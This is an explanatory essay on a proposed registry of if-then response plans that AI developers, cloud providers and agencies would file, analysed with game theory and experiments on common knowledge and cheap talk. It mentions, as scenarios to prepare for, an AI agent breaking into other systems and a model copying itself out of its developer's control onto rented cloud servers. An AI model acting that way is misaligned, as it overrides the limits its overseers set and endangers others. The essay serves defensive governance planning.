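# Conditional response plans as commitments among frontier AI developers and regulators

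## What is a conditional response plan, and who would file one?

A conditional response plan (response plan for short) is a dated set of if-then commitments in a standard form, which an organisation files with an outside body to state what it will do when a given scenario occurs. An if-then commitment is a promise that "if X happens, we will do Y", where X is an observable event or measurement called the trigger. For example, a developer might write: "If one of our AI agents breaks into another organisation's systems, we will shut the agent down within an hour and send our logs to the owner of those systems." Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time, have the most reason to write a response plan. But a developer has limited power over an AI system that is already running uncontrolled on somebody else's computers, so cloud providers,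 operators of infrastructure such as power grids, and public agencies would need plans too.

No one has reported a working registry of such plans. Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, proposed one in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), a short conceptual paper that presents an argument and a design but tests neither. The design's components are older, and companies have used some of them since 2023.

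### From pausing rules to response plans

Conditional response plans build on an idea in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, wanted each developer to write down in advance how much dangerous capability its current safeguards could handle, and at what point it would have to stop. A good policy, in METR's account, had five parts: limits (which observations would show that continuing is unsafe), protections, evaluations to catch a model nearing the limits, a response if a model passed the limits before the protections had caught up, and a way for outsiders to check that the developer was keeping its word. The response involved only the developer, which would pause and handle the dangerous model with care.

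On 19 September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, as these policies are generally called. Eleven others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The most notable clause in Anthropic's policy, as the company described it in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was a commitment to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic has since rewritten that commitment.

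Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, gave it a more general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The commitment in his example takes effect if a model's coaching could give a malicious person without deep expertise a substantial chance, say above 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release or keep the model.

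Conditional response plans appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can agree to the same plan. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year can expect real safeguards then, while someone who never expects one is agreeing to little more than some testing. Such triggers have also affected what developers do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI made a similar announcement about the "critical" level for cyberattack capability in its own framework, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

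Still, the "then" in Karnofsky's example consists only of safeguards that must be in place before anyone is harmed. Karnofsky acknowledged that if-then commitments mainly suit risks where prevention is feasible, and that harms that build up over many small incidents may call for noticing and reacting, with less weight on precommitment. Mengesha argues that an organisation can combine the two by committing in advance to how it will react.

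### After prevention has failed

Mengesha argues that extra effort should achieve most in preparation, because even prevention that works 99 per cent of the time will let something through in a system this large and tangled, and few institutions have prepared together for that. Mengesha does not think developers should spend less on prevention, and grants that it remains the best use of effort for the very worst risks. The case for putting extra effort into preparation rests on judgement, since Mengesha gives no estimate of what either kind of spending returns. A reader who thinks prevention is badly underfunded could accept every premise and still put the extra money there.

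Mengesha's examples of this gap include a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is, and a cyberattack that spreads into the biosafety systems of research laboratories. Existing frameworks sort risks by type of hazard and leave the decisions to one company, and Mengesha finds no explicit trigger in them for events like these. The people responding to such an event would be having the important conversations for the first time during it.

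OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it keeps an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging an incident's severity, alerting the right teams, containing the damage and reporting to the authorities where the law requires it. It has published only a two-page outline of that plan, which doesn't describe what OpenAI would do in any specific scenario. OpenAI went further after a security incident in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert from its monitoring system is false. A regulator or a cloud provider can learn from that rule when OpenAI will stop its own work, but not whom it would call next or what it would want them to do.

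*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives some independent support to the wider diagnosis. It describes current incident response as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for tested playbooks for each role, from model providers to regulators.

An organisation can keep a playbook to itself, but Mengesha also says that organisations should show their plans to one another, along with the reasoning that leads from trigger to action. The paper calls this "note-exchange". Knowing the trigger alone is often not enough. For example, a developer might announce that it will restrict a model if the model shows severe cyber capability. A hospital network that depends on the model needs to know who will decide, on what evidence, and whether the restriction would apply to every customer at once or only to suspicious accounts. Organisations that cannot agree on how likely a disaster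 is can still exchange notes, because planning for an event does not commit them to a view of its probability.

### How the registry would work

Mengesha calls the proposed body the Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain it, and an independent technical panel would set the scenarios. The panel's membership would rotate to make it harder for the companies under review to take it over.

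A scenario might be one that appears in a follow-up paper by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*: an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Every organisation with a part in the scenario would then file a plan. Mengesha's diagram of the registry gives each filing three fields, "If", "Then" and "With", for the trigger, the action, and the resources that the filer has committed to it. Filings would carry a date and follow one format, so that the authority could lay them side by side. For the runaway model, three of them might look like this (the entries are invented):

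| Filer | If | Then | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | We find a copy of our model's weights outside our network | We ask the cloud provider to cut off the account within an hour | A security team on call day and night |
| Cloud provider | A public agency orders us to cut off a customer | We cut off the account within an hour | One engineer on every shift |
| Public agency | A developer reports a runaway model | We open an investigation and issue guidance within two days | Four technical staff, in office hours |

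Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they fail because the developer is counting on a shutdown that the cloud provider will carry out only on an agency's order, and the agency has no plan to give one. The registry's third step, which Mengesha calls harmonisation, is where such problems are found. The authority looks for gaps and overlaps, scores and stress-tests the plans, and suggests improvements. Drills follow, and problems found in them or in real incidents are used to update the list of scenarios, after which the filers revise their plans. Mengesha would also tie rewards and forfeitable bonds to the plans, and would let the authority withhold the filings themselves from the public.

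Companies in other industries have long kept risk registers, which list known hazards with their likelihood, their impact and the response to each. Conditional response plans differ in that filers would have to write about failures that have not happened yet. Mengesha also draws on three other precedents. Under the International Health Regulations, states must report certain disease events within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events provides a common vocabulary, which avoids arguments over terms during an accident. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the owners and operators in each sector of critical infrastructure. Mengesha concedes that these analogies are imperfect, because outbreaks and reactor accidents take a recognisable form, which many AI failures do not, and the older regimes had decades to build trust and learn from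 their mistakes.

### The smallest version

The full design requires a good deal from a government, but Mengesha's minimum version needs only a curated set of scenarios, organisations willing to file plans, a body to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises, in which the people who would handle a crisis talk through an imaginary one. One country, two countries by agreement, or a consortium of developers could start, provided they keep their procedures compatible enough to join up later.

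Mengesha and colleagues have begun work on the scenarios, building a library that covers four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. They chose scenarios for variety, without regard to likelihood, by combining answers to yes-or-no questions such as whether anyone intended the outcome and whether the AI acted without human approval. They then rated government capabilities against the library, but covered only 13 of 65, with at most two ratings each. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government would need 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, and it could improvise hardly any of the 13 during the emergency. The team rightly treats these results as tentative, given so few ratings, but they bear on who should file, because a developer's plan that ends with "we will notify the authorities"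 does little good if the authorities have no plan for responding. Nobody filed a response plan in this pilot, so it did not test the registry itself.

A possible host for a consortium version may also be forming. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) gives the American regulator of brokers and investment firms as the model. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could collect response plans if its founders wanted it to, but without public agencies among the filers, it would miss the kind of gap shown in the table above.

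### Why few organisations would file

Mengesha expects organisations to produce too few plans of this kind if left to themselves, because preparedness is a public good whose benefits spread across everyone a crisis would touch, while the costs fall on whoever prepares. Suppose a plan is worth 3 to each of ten organisations, including its author, and costs the author 12. The group would gain 30 in total, but the author would gain only 3, so it does not write the plan. In general, if *n* organisations each gain *b* from a plan that costs its author *c*, the plan is worth having whenever *nb* > *c*, but a self-interested author will write it only when *b* > *c*.

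Filing a conditional response plan has several drawbacks. Somebody has to map the scenarios, find signs that staff can measure, and keep measuring them for years, or the system decays into an occasional check-in. If a trigger is too sensitive, it raises false alarms and the people who have to act on it stop trusting it. If it is not sensitive enough, harm builds up unnoticed. When a trigger does fire, the developer may have to slow its development work or narrow the use of a product. A less obvious drawback is that filing a plan gives up the advantages of vagueness. A developer that has never stated when it would pause can offer a pause to a regulator as a concession and keep its competitors guessing.

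This account of incentives is plausible, but taken alone it would also predict that few companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which take work and limit their freedom of action. A dozen companies have published them. A response plan also brings some benefit to the organisation that files it. The developer in the table, for example, has good reason to want the cloud provider to know what it will ask for. Organisations would therefore probably file readily for scenarios in which they need help from others, and hold back where the plan would require them to give up a product or pause, though nobody has tested this.

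The argument is also in some tension with the minimum version, which assumes willing filers when Mengesha has just explained why there would be few of them. Mengesha answers that even a partial registry reduces uncertainty among those who join, and that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later. The value of a partial registry depends on who joins. If the one cloud provider in the scenario stays out, the developer still has to guess whether anyone will cut off the account.

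## Why must the plans be common knowledge and not merely known?

Some parts of a response plan work as soon as the right organisation has read them. The developer with the runaway model only has to read the cloud provider's plan to learn whether the provider will cut off the account. It hardly matters whether the provider knows that the developer has read it, because the provider's engineers will act on an order either way. Rival developers deciding whether to hold back have a harder problem, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so each must also consider what the other expects of it.

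Mengesha argues that it is not common knowledge how the major organisations would behave once their triggers are met, and that dated, comparable filings would make it so. He says little about why ordinary knowledge would not be enough, or what besides a standard format would make a filing common knowledge. Philosophers and economists have worked on both questions since the 1960s.

### Two developers and a choice

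Suppose two developers have each promised restraint, meaning a costly safety action such as pausing a training run, if their newest models turn out to be dangerous. The models are dangerous, and each developer must now choose between restraint and continuing. The table shows what a developer gets from each combination of choices, in invented units where more is better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival continues |
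|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 9 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 8 | 7 |

Each developer does best when both hold back. It does worst when it holds back alone, because it loses ground to its rival and the danger arrives anyway. Neither has a reason to switch if both are holding back, since continuing alone would lower its payoff from 9 to 8, or if both are continuing, since holding back alone would lower it from 7 to 0. Game theorists call each of these stable outcomes a Nash equilibrium, and a game with this pattern a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each.

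The outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability one developer assigns to its rival restraining. The developer's expected payoff is 9*p* if it restrains and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p* if it continues, so restraint is at least as good when *p* ≥ 7/8. A developer that is 80 per cent sure its rival will restrain should still continue, because its expected payoff is 7.8 from continuing and 7.2 from restraint. The threshold is this high because, compared with continuing, restraint gains a developer 1 if its rival also restrains and loses it 7 if its rival does not.

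The more rivals there are, the more reliable each must be. Suppose a developer faces four rivals, and its restraint is wasted if even one continues. If each holds back with probability *q*, independently of the others, all four hold back with probability *q*⁴, which reaches 7/8 only when *q* is about 96.7 per cent. A reliability of 90 per cent would be enough with a single rival, but four such rivals all hold back only 66 per cent of the time. Rivals responding to the same event will probably not act independently, though, and the more correlated their choices are, the closer the required reliability of each falls to 7/8.

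The most important of the invented payoffs is the 8 a developer gets for continuing while its rival restrains. If it were 10, the developer would do better to continue whatever its rival did, even if it were certain the rival would restrain. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which common knowledge of plans does not solve. Real developers may well face something closer to that than to the game in the table, in which case they would need a penalty for continuing as well as information about each other.

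### Knowing that others know

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge when, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave an early full account of the idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people can settle on a language or a side of the road without signing an agreement. The economist Robert Aumann put it into mathematical form in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

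Under Aumann's definition, a fact is common knowledge between developers A and B only if it holds in every situation on a list built in steps. The list starts with every situation that A cannot rule out. For each of those, the next step adds every situation that B could not rule out if that situation were the true one. The steps continue in the same way, alternating between A and B.

Suppose the registry sends A and B confidential copies of each other's plans and tells neither that the other has a copy. Both plans promise restraint, and both developers know it, so the promises are mutual knowledge. But they are not common knowledge, because A cannot rule out that B received nothing, and in that case B could not rule out that A had promised nothing. This matters in practice because B will probably continue if it expects A to, and A knows this.

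People can't think through an endless list, and they don't need to, because common knowledge also has a finite, self-referential definition. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives it for two people, Ed and Sally: both know about an event, and both know this whole statement, including the part about knowing it. Two people who watch a car crash while standing next to each other have common knowledge of it immediately, and can work out any particular layer if they need it.

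### Why confirming a message does not help

Asking B to confirm that it has the plan would not settle A's doubt, as a standard puzzle called the coordinated attack shows. Two generals camp on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but whoever attacks alone will lose an army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger on the way. The first general proposes an attack at dawn and waits to hear that the proposal arrived. The second general sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived.

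Suppose that some number of messages were enough to make both generals attack, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sent the last message cannot tell whether it got through, and so must be ready to attack either way. The recipient must then attack even if the message never comes, or the sender might attack alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number, so no number of messages is enough.

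*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that the plan fails even if the developers, unlike the generals, would settle for good odds instead of certainty. Its example can be applied to the two developers, using the probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. There is a 51 per cent chance that the models are harmless, in which case continuing is better whatever the rival does, and a 49 per cent chance that they are dangerous, in which case the payoffs in the table apply. Only A can tell which is true. If the models are dangerous, A's computer automatically emails B's, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost.

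If B has received nothing, either there is no danger (51 per cent) or there is danger and the first email got lost (0.49 per cent). B therefore puts the chance of danger at about 1 per cent and continues.

Suppose A has sent its first email and heard nothing back. A knows that the danger is real, but it doesn't know whether its email got lost, which had a 1 per cent chance of happening, or B's confirmation did, which had a 0.99 per cent chance. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case B has received nothing and will continue. The probability that B will restrain is therefore just under one half at best, far below the 7/8 A needs, so A continues too.

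If B has received one email and sent a confirmation but heard nothing since, it reasons the same way. The confirmation is slightly more likely than not to have been lost, which would leave A in the position just described, where A continues. So B continues too. The same argument applies after any number of messages. On average, about a hundred get through before one is lost. By then both developers know that the danger is real and know a great deal about each other's knowledge, but still neither restrains itself.

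Rubinstein presents the result as a paradox, and few real executives would follow the reasoning to the end. But the theoretical result is fairly robust. A later paper, *Faulty Communication*, derives the same conclusion with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. A round of bilateral calls between AI developers could therefore fail to create the common knowledge that a single meeting would.

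### What people do when they share a loudspeaker

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and two colleagues tested whether the difference between common knowledge and merely shared knowledge matters to people. Participants played butchers and bakers online. In the version that the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes, a baker could make dinner rolls for a small profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would do so only if the price was high enough.

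In an experiment Thomas describes in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15 per cent of participants tried to work together when a messenger told only the baker the day's price (private knowledge). About 50 per cent tried when the messenger told both players but did not tell one of them how much the other knew (shared knowledge), and about 85 per cent tried when a loudspeaker announced the price to the whole market (common knowledge). Both players knew the price in the shared and common conditions, so the jump from 50 to 85 per cent came from what they knew about each other's knowledge.

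This is good evidence that people treat common knowledge differently from things that are merely known, although the participants were playing for small sums and had no board or shareholders to answer to. The figures also show how demanding the developers' game is, since a rival who restrained 85 per cent of the time would still fall just short of 7/8.

In *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, Deutchman (2023) used a game with more players to investigate the reason for the effect. Each member of a group of six received 30 cents and could put all or none of it into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally only if enough members contributed (two, four or six, depending on the condition). Otherwise, contributors lost their money. Some participants learned that everyone had seen the same instructions and that everyone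 knew this. Others learned that only they knew the required number for certain.

In a study of 5,580 participants, people contributed more often when the required number of contributors was common knowledge. Common knowledge worked by changing how many others they expected to contribute and how sure they were of those predictions. A registry would rely on the same mechanism. But Deutchman compared common knowledge with private knowledge, so these results cannot show how much of the benefit mutual knowledge alone would have brought.

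A smaller experiment suggests that mutual knowledge alone might raise cooperation quite a lot. Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012), in *You Better Play 7*, advised pairs of players to choose the strategy that was best for both, and varied what the players knew about each other's knowledge of the advice. The advice raised cooperation in every treatment, including those with only mutual knowledge, which the experimenters found somewhat surprising. But their players had thirteen rounds to see how others behaved. Developers in their first serious AI emergency would have no earlier rounds to learn from, so the results of the butchers and bakers experiment are probably the better guide.

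### Where the danger lies

Mengesha supports the case for a registry with a different experiment, from climate research. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips in total, a "catastrophe" cost every member €15.

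In one treatment, the students knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others, they knew only that a computer would draw it at random from a range: 145 to 155, 140 to 160, 135 to 165, or 100 to 200. Before buying, every student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. The pledges were not binding, but every student saw them and knew that the others would see them too.

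Theory predicts a sharp change in behaviour as the range of possible thresholds widens. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, net of the €0.05 returned, and a catastrophe would cost the buyer €15. If the range is ten chips wide, one more chip cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is twenty chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75, so a selfish player will leave it to others to buy. The chip stops being worth its price when the range exceeds 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by €0.95.

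The students behaved much as the theory predicts:

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 treatment still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. Of the thirty groups beyond the dividing line, only one reduced its risk, by 7 per cent.

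Mengesha takes these results to show that cooperation collapses when players are unsure where a threshold lies or what crossing it would do, and attributes the collapse to uncertainty about how others will respond. This goes beyond the evidence. Barrett and Dannenberg varied only the location of the threshold. In their earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), cooperation held up when players were unsure how bad the consequences would be. The students in the 2014 experiment had common knowledge of one another's pledges in every treatment, yet cooperation still collapsed. Doubts about the other players may have made the collapse worse, but the wide range had already removed each player's own reason to contribute.

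Response plans could reduce uncertainty about what others will do, but they cannot show when a catastrophic capability will appear. If it might appear at any point in the next several generations of models, one developer's decision to hold back for a few months changes the odds of catastrophe very little, however well that developer knows its rivals' plans. A shared trigger gives everyone a definite line to watch, but crossing the line does not itself cause the catastrophe, so a developer can still be tempted to go a little past it.

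Plans are more promising when developers agree on where the danger begins. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which three rich and three poor players had to reach a threshold they all knew. The software forced the poor players to contribute in the first three rounds, and the rich players went on contributing much less afterwards. When players could announce how much they intended to contribute, groups were much more likely to avoid catastrophe, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor were willing to trust them.

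Better measurement may help with the rest. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. At a threshold of $120, 90 per cent of the groups that knew the figure would have escaped catastrophe, against 30 per cent of those that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 raised the success rate only to 40 per cent, while narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised it to 70 per cent. With ten groups per treatment, even the larger improvement was not statistically significant, though the more precise warning significantly increased contributions after it arrived. For AI developers, the equivalent would be evaluations that show fairly precisely how close a model is to a dangerous capability.

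Cooperation does not always collapse under uncertainty, either. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Colombian fishers playing a game about a shared fishery took less when they did not know the threshold than when they did. The researchers suggest that uncertainty can make people more cautious when they depend heavily on the resource. It is hard to say whether AI developers resemble the fishers or the students.

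### What a public event adds

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people coordinate because everyone present can see that everyone else is present. *Beyond unison*, an article about making music together, applies the point to people standing in a circle, who can all see one another and can see that this is so. De Freitas and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the residents of an apartment building all look through cracks in their curtains and see someone vandalising the courtyard, but none of them knows that anyone else has seen it.

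Confidential filings could leave developers in the position of those residents, because a developer can't learn from a date and a standard format who else has read a plan. The filers would also need to know who received which plans, and to know that the others know it. Common knowledge always belongs to a particular group, so the plans would not have to be published to the world. Filers could make them common knowledge by going through them together in one room, as they might in the tabletop exercises in Mengesha's minimum version.

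People seem to grasp the significance of a public event easily. De Freitas and colleagues showed participants videos of, for example, two security guards seeing a coffee spill, and asked whether the guards could be said to have a belief containing 18 layers of "knows that". When the guards had watched the spill in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants agreed. When each had watched from a hiding place, 17.5 per cent still agreed, although the right answer was no. An executive who makes the same mistake might assume that a rival knows the contents of a plan it has never opened, and end up exercising restraint alone.

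Frontier AI developers have already had one public event of roughly this kind. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and added that developers should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

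Many of the signatories had presumably worried about the pace of development before, but now each could see the others' names on the same page and knew that the others could too. The signatures are evidence about payoffs in the developers' game, since they suggest that influential people at each company would value the option of slowing down together, but they do not settle which of the two equilibria the companies would reach. The signatories named no trigger, promised no action, and were not asking any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Filed response plans would have to state what each company would do and when, which the statement left out.

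### How close to common knowledge is close enough?

A sceptic could object that nobody ever has common knowledge in the strict sense. Someone in the room may have been looking at a phone, and an email to every filer may land in one filer's spam folder. The sceptic might add that if Rubinstein's developers fail to coordinate after a hundred confirmations, a registry has no chance of succeeding.

The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet answered this objection in 1989 with a weaker notion, common *p*-belief. An event is common *p*-belief when everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. When *p* is close to 1, common *p*-belief supports nearly the same behaviour as common knowledge.

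Suppose that in the developers' game the registry sends both developers a single notice when the danger is real, and each has a 95 per cent chance of reading it in time, independently of the other. Neither tells the other that it has read the notice. A developer that has read it is therefore 95 per cent sure that its rival has too. If both follow the rule "restrain if you have read the notice", restraint yields an average payoff of 9 × 0.95 = 8.55 and continuing yields 7.95, so a developer that has read the notice does better by restraining. A developer that has not read it thinks danger unlikely and continues.

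One notice that is 95 per cent reliable can succeed where a long exchange of emails, each 99 per cent reliable, fails because of the confirmations. Whenever a confirmation fails to arrive, the developer waiting for it has to put the odds that its own last message arrived at about even, far below the required 7/8. If A's computer sent one email and B's never sent confirmations, A would be 99 per cent sure that B had received it, and both could restrain.

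The notice does not guarantee restraint, because it is still an equilibrium for both developers to continue. Also, in about one emergency in ten, only one of the two would read it in time and would restrain alone. With four rivals, a 95 per cent reliable notice is no longer good enough, since all four would read it in time in only 81 per cent of emergencies. A registry for the whole industry would need a more dependable channel than one for two companies, probably a meeting or a group call.

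Even a perfect channel establishes only that everyone has read the plans, and a developer also has to believe that its rivals will follow them. If it is 95 per cent sure that its rival has read the notice, and 90 per cent sure that a rival who has read it will do as promised, it can be only 85.5 per cent sure of restraint, and it should continue.

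## Why do announcements cost so little, and when do they inform anyway?

Once everyone has read the plans, each developer still has to decide whether to believe them. A promise of restraint takes a few minutes to write, and its author can later ignore it without penalty unless somebody attaches a consequence to it. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative. Someone who texts a friend "I'm at the north entrance" could be lying, but the friend can safely believe the message because both of them want to meet. AI developers' interests overlap less fully, and the value of their announcements depends on how much they overlap.

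### How much a free message can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a person with private knowledge can convey by talk alone. Their analysis fits a developer reporting to a regulator. Suppose only the developer knows how dangerous its new AI model is, on a scale from 0 to 100 where every value is equally likely. The regulator wants the level of restriction to equal the level of danger, while the developer wants it 10 points lower.

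Exact reports would not work. If the regulator believed them, a developer whose model was at 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, the developer would then subtract 20, and the reports would soon be uninformative.

A vaguer report can still inform the regulator. Suppose the developer says only whether the danger is under or over 70, and the regulator sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 or 85. A developer whose model is at 60 wants restrictions of 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it truthfully says "under 70". A developer whose model is at 80 wants restrictions of 70, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully says "over 70". In both cases, lying would move the restrictions further from what the developer wants.

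If the developer wants restrictions only 5 points lighter than the regulator does, it can convey three levels of danger, with breaks at about 53 and 87. If it wants them 25 or more points lighter, it can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel's main result is that the further apart the interests of speaker and listener are, the less a free message can convey. Even when their interests are close, the regulator may ignore everything it hears, and then the developer has no reason to make its announcements informative. Frontier safety frameworks sort dangerous capabilities into a few broad levels, though probably more because the tests are imprecise than for strategic reasons.

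### Two tests for a promise

The developer in that example reports a fact. A response plan mostly states an intention, which its author can still change. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin proposed two tests for such statements in *Cheap Talk* (1996):

1. If the listener believed the announcement, would the speaker want to do as announced?
2. Would the speaker want the listener to believe the announcement only if it were true?

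The text about the north entrance passes both tests. In the stag hunt between two developers, a promise of restraint passes the first, because if the rival believes the promise and restrains, the developer gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it.

The promise fails the second test. A developer that intends to continue gets 8 if its rival restrains and 7 if its rival continues, so it also wants its rival to believe that it will restrain. Both honest and dishonest developers would therefore make the promise, and the rival learns nothing from it. Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), using the same payoffs.

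Aumann's objection is strong but incomplete, because a developer that expects its rival to believe its promise would do better to keep it. A false promise makes sense only for a developer that has already decided to continue, perhaps because it doubts that any promise will persuade its rival. Farrell and Rabin found the objection forceful but suspected that talk would often help in a stag hunt anyway.

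In the prisoner's dilemma, where the 8 becomes a 10, the promise also fails the first test, because a developer does better by breaking the promise if its rival believes it. A free message should then have no effect on what either developer does.

Real announcements can have the same weakness. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). All three may have meant it. But a chief executive who planned to continue at full speed would have reason to say the same thing, because they would also benefit if rivals slowed down.

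### What people do with free messages

Experiments suggest that talk helps more than the strict theory allows. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross had anonymous pairs play a stag hunt for points that improved their odds of winning a cash prize. A safe choice paid 800 whatever the other player did. A risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, players in some sessions could announce what they intended to do, and nothing bound them to it. The results come from the second half of the sessions, when players had some experience:

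| Who could send a message | Pairs in which both took the risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% |
| One player | 53% |
| Both players | 91% |

One-way messages probably did worse because the sender heard nothing back and had to guess whether the listener was convinced. This suggests that exchanging plans would work better than an announcement by a single company.

The game made it easy for talk to work, however, because a player who meant to play safe got 800 whatever the other player did and so had nothing to gain by lying. Two later experiments used games closer to Aumann's, in which even a player who intends to play safe wants the other to take the risk, and reached different conclusions.

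In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness let one player in each pair send a message. Messages were effective when senders announced a choice before making it, contrary to Aumann's prediction, and less effective when senders chose first and announced afterwards. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001), Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton had both players send messages, and compared a game like Cooper's with one like Aumann's. Messages led players towards the better outcome, but agreements were more fragile in the game like Aumann's, much as Aumann had argued.

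The two experiments differ in their payoffs and in who could speak, so neither refutes the other. Charness's comparison of speaking before and after choosing is more useful for understanding response plans. A promise made before choosing can still affect the speaker's own choice, because keeping it becomes worthwhile if the listener believes it. A player who has already chosen speaks only to influence the listener. A developer that files its plan a year before any emergency is more like the player who speaks first, unless its executives have already privately decided what they will do.

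Talk also works because many people dislike lying. Uri Gneezy measured this in *Deception* (2005), where one player knew what two options would pay and told the other which to choose. When a lie would gain the sender $1 and cost the listener $1, 36 per cent of senders lied. The share was 17 per cent when the lie would still gain the sender $1 but cost the listener $10, and 52 per cent when both amounts were $10.

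Even a modest reluctance to lie can make a promise informative enough to change what a developer should do. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival intends to restrain and a 20 per cent chance that it intends to continue. If both kinds of rival would promise restraint, the promise leaves the probability of restraint at 80 per cent, below the 87.5 per cent that the stag hunt requires. If half of those who intend to continue would refuse to make a false promise, the probability that a rival who promises will restrain rises to 80/(80 + 10), or about 89 per cent, so the developer should restrain too.

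Counting on that effect among AI companies would be risky. Gneezy's senders lied more often when they had more to gain, and a frontier model is worth far more than the $10 at stake in the experiment. A company can also break a promise without anyone having lied, because the executive who sincerely made it may have left by the time the trigger is met.

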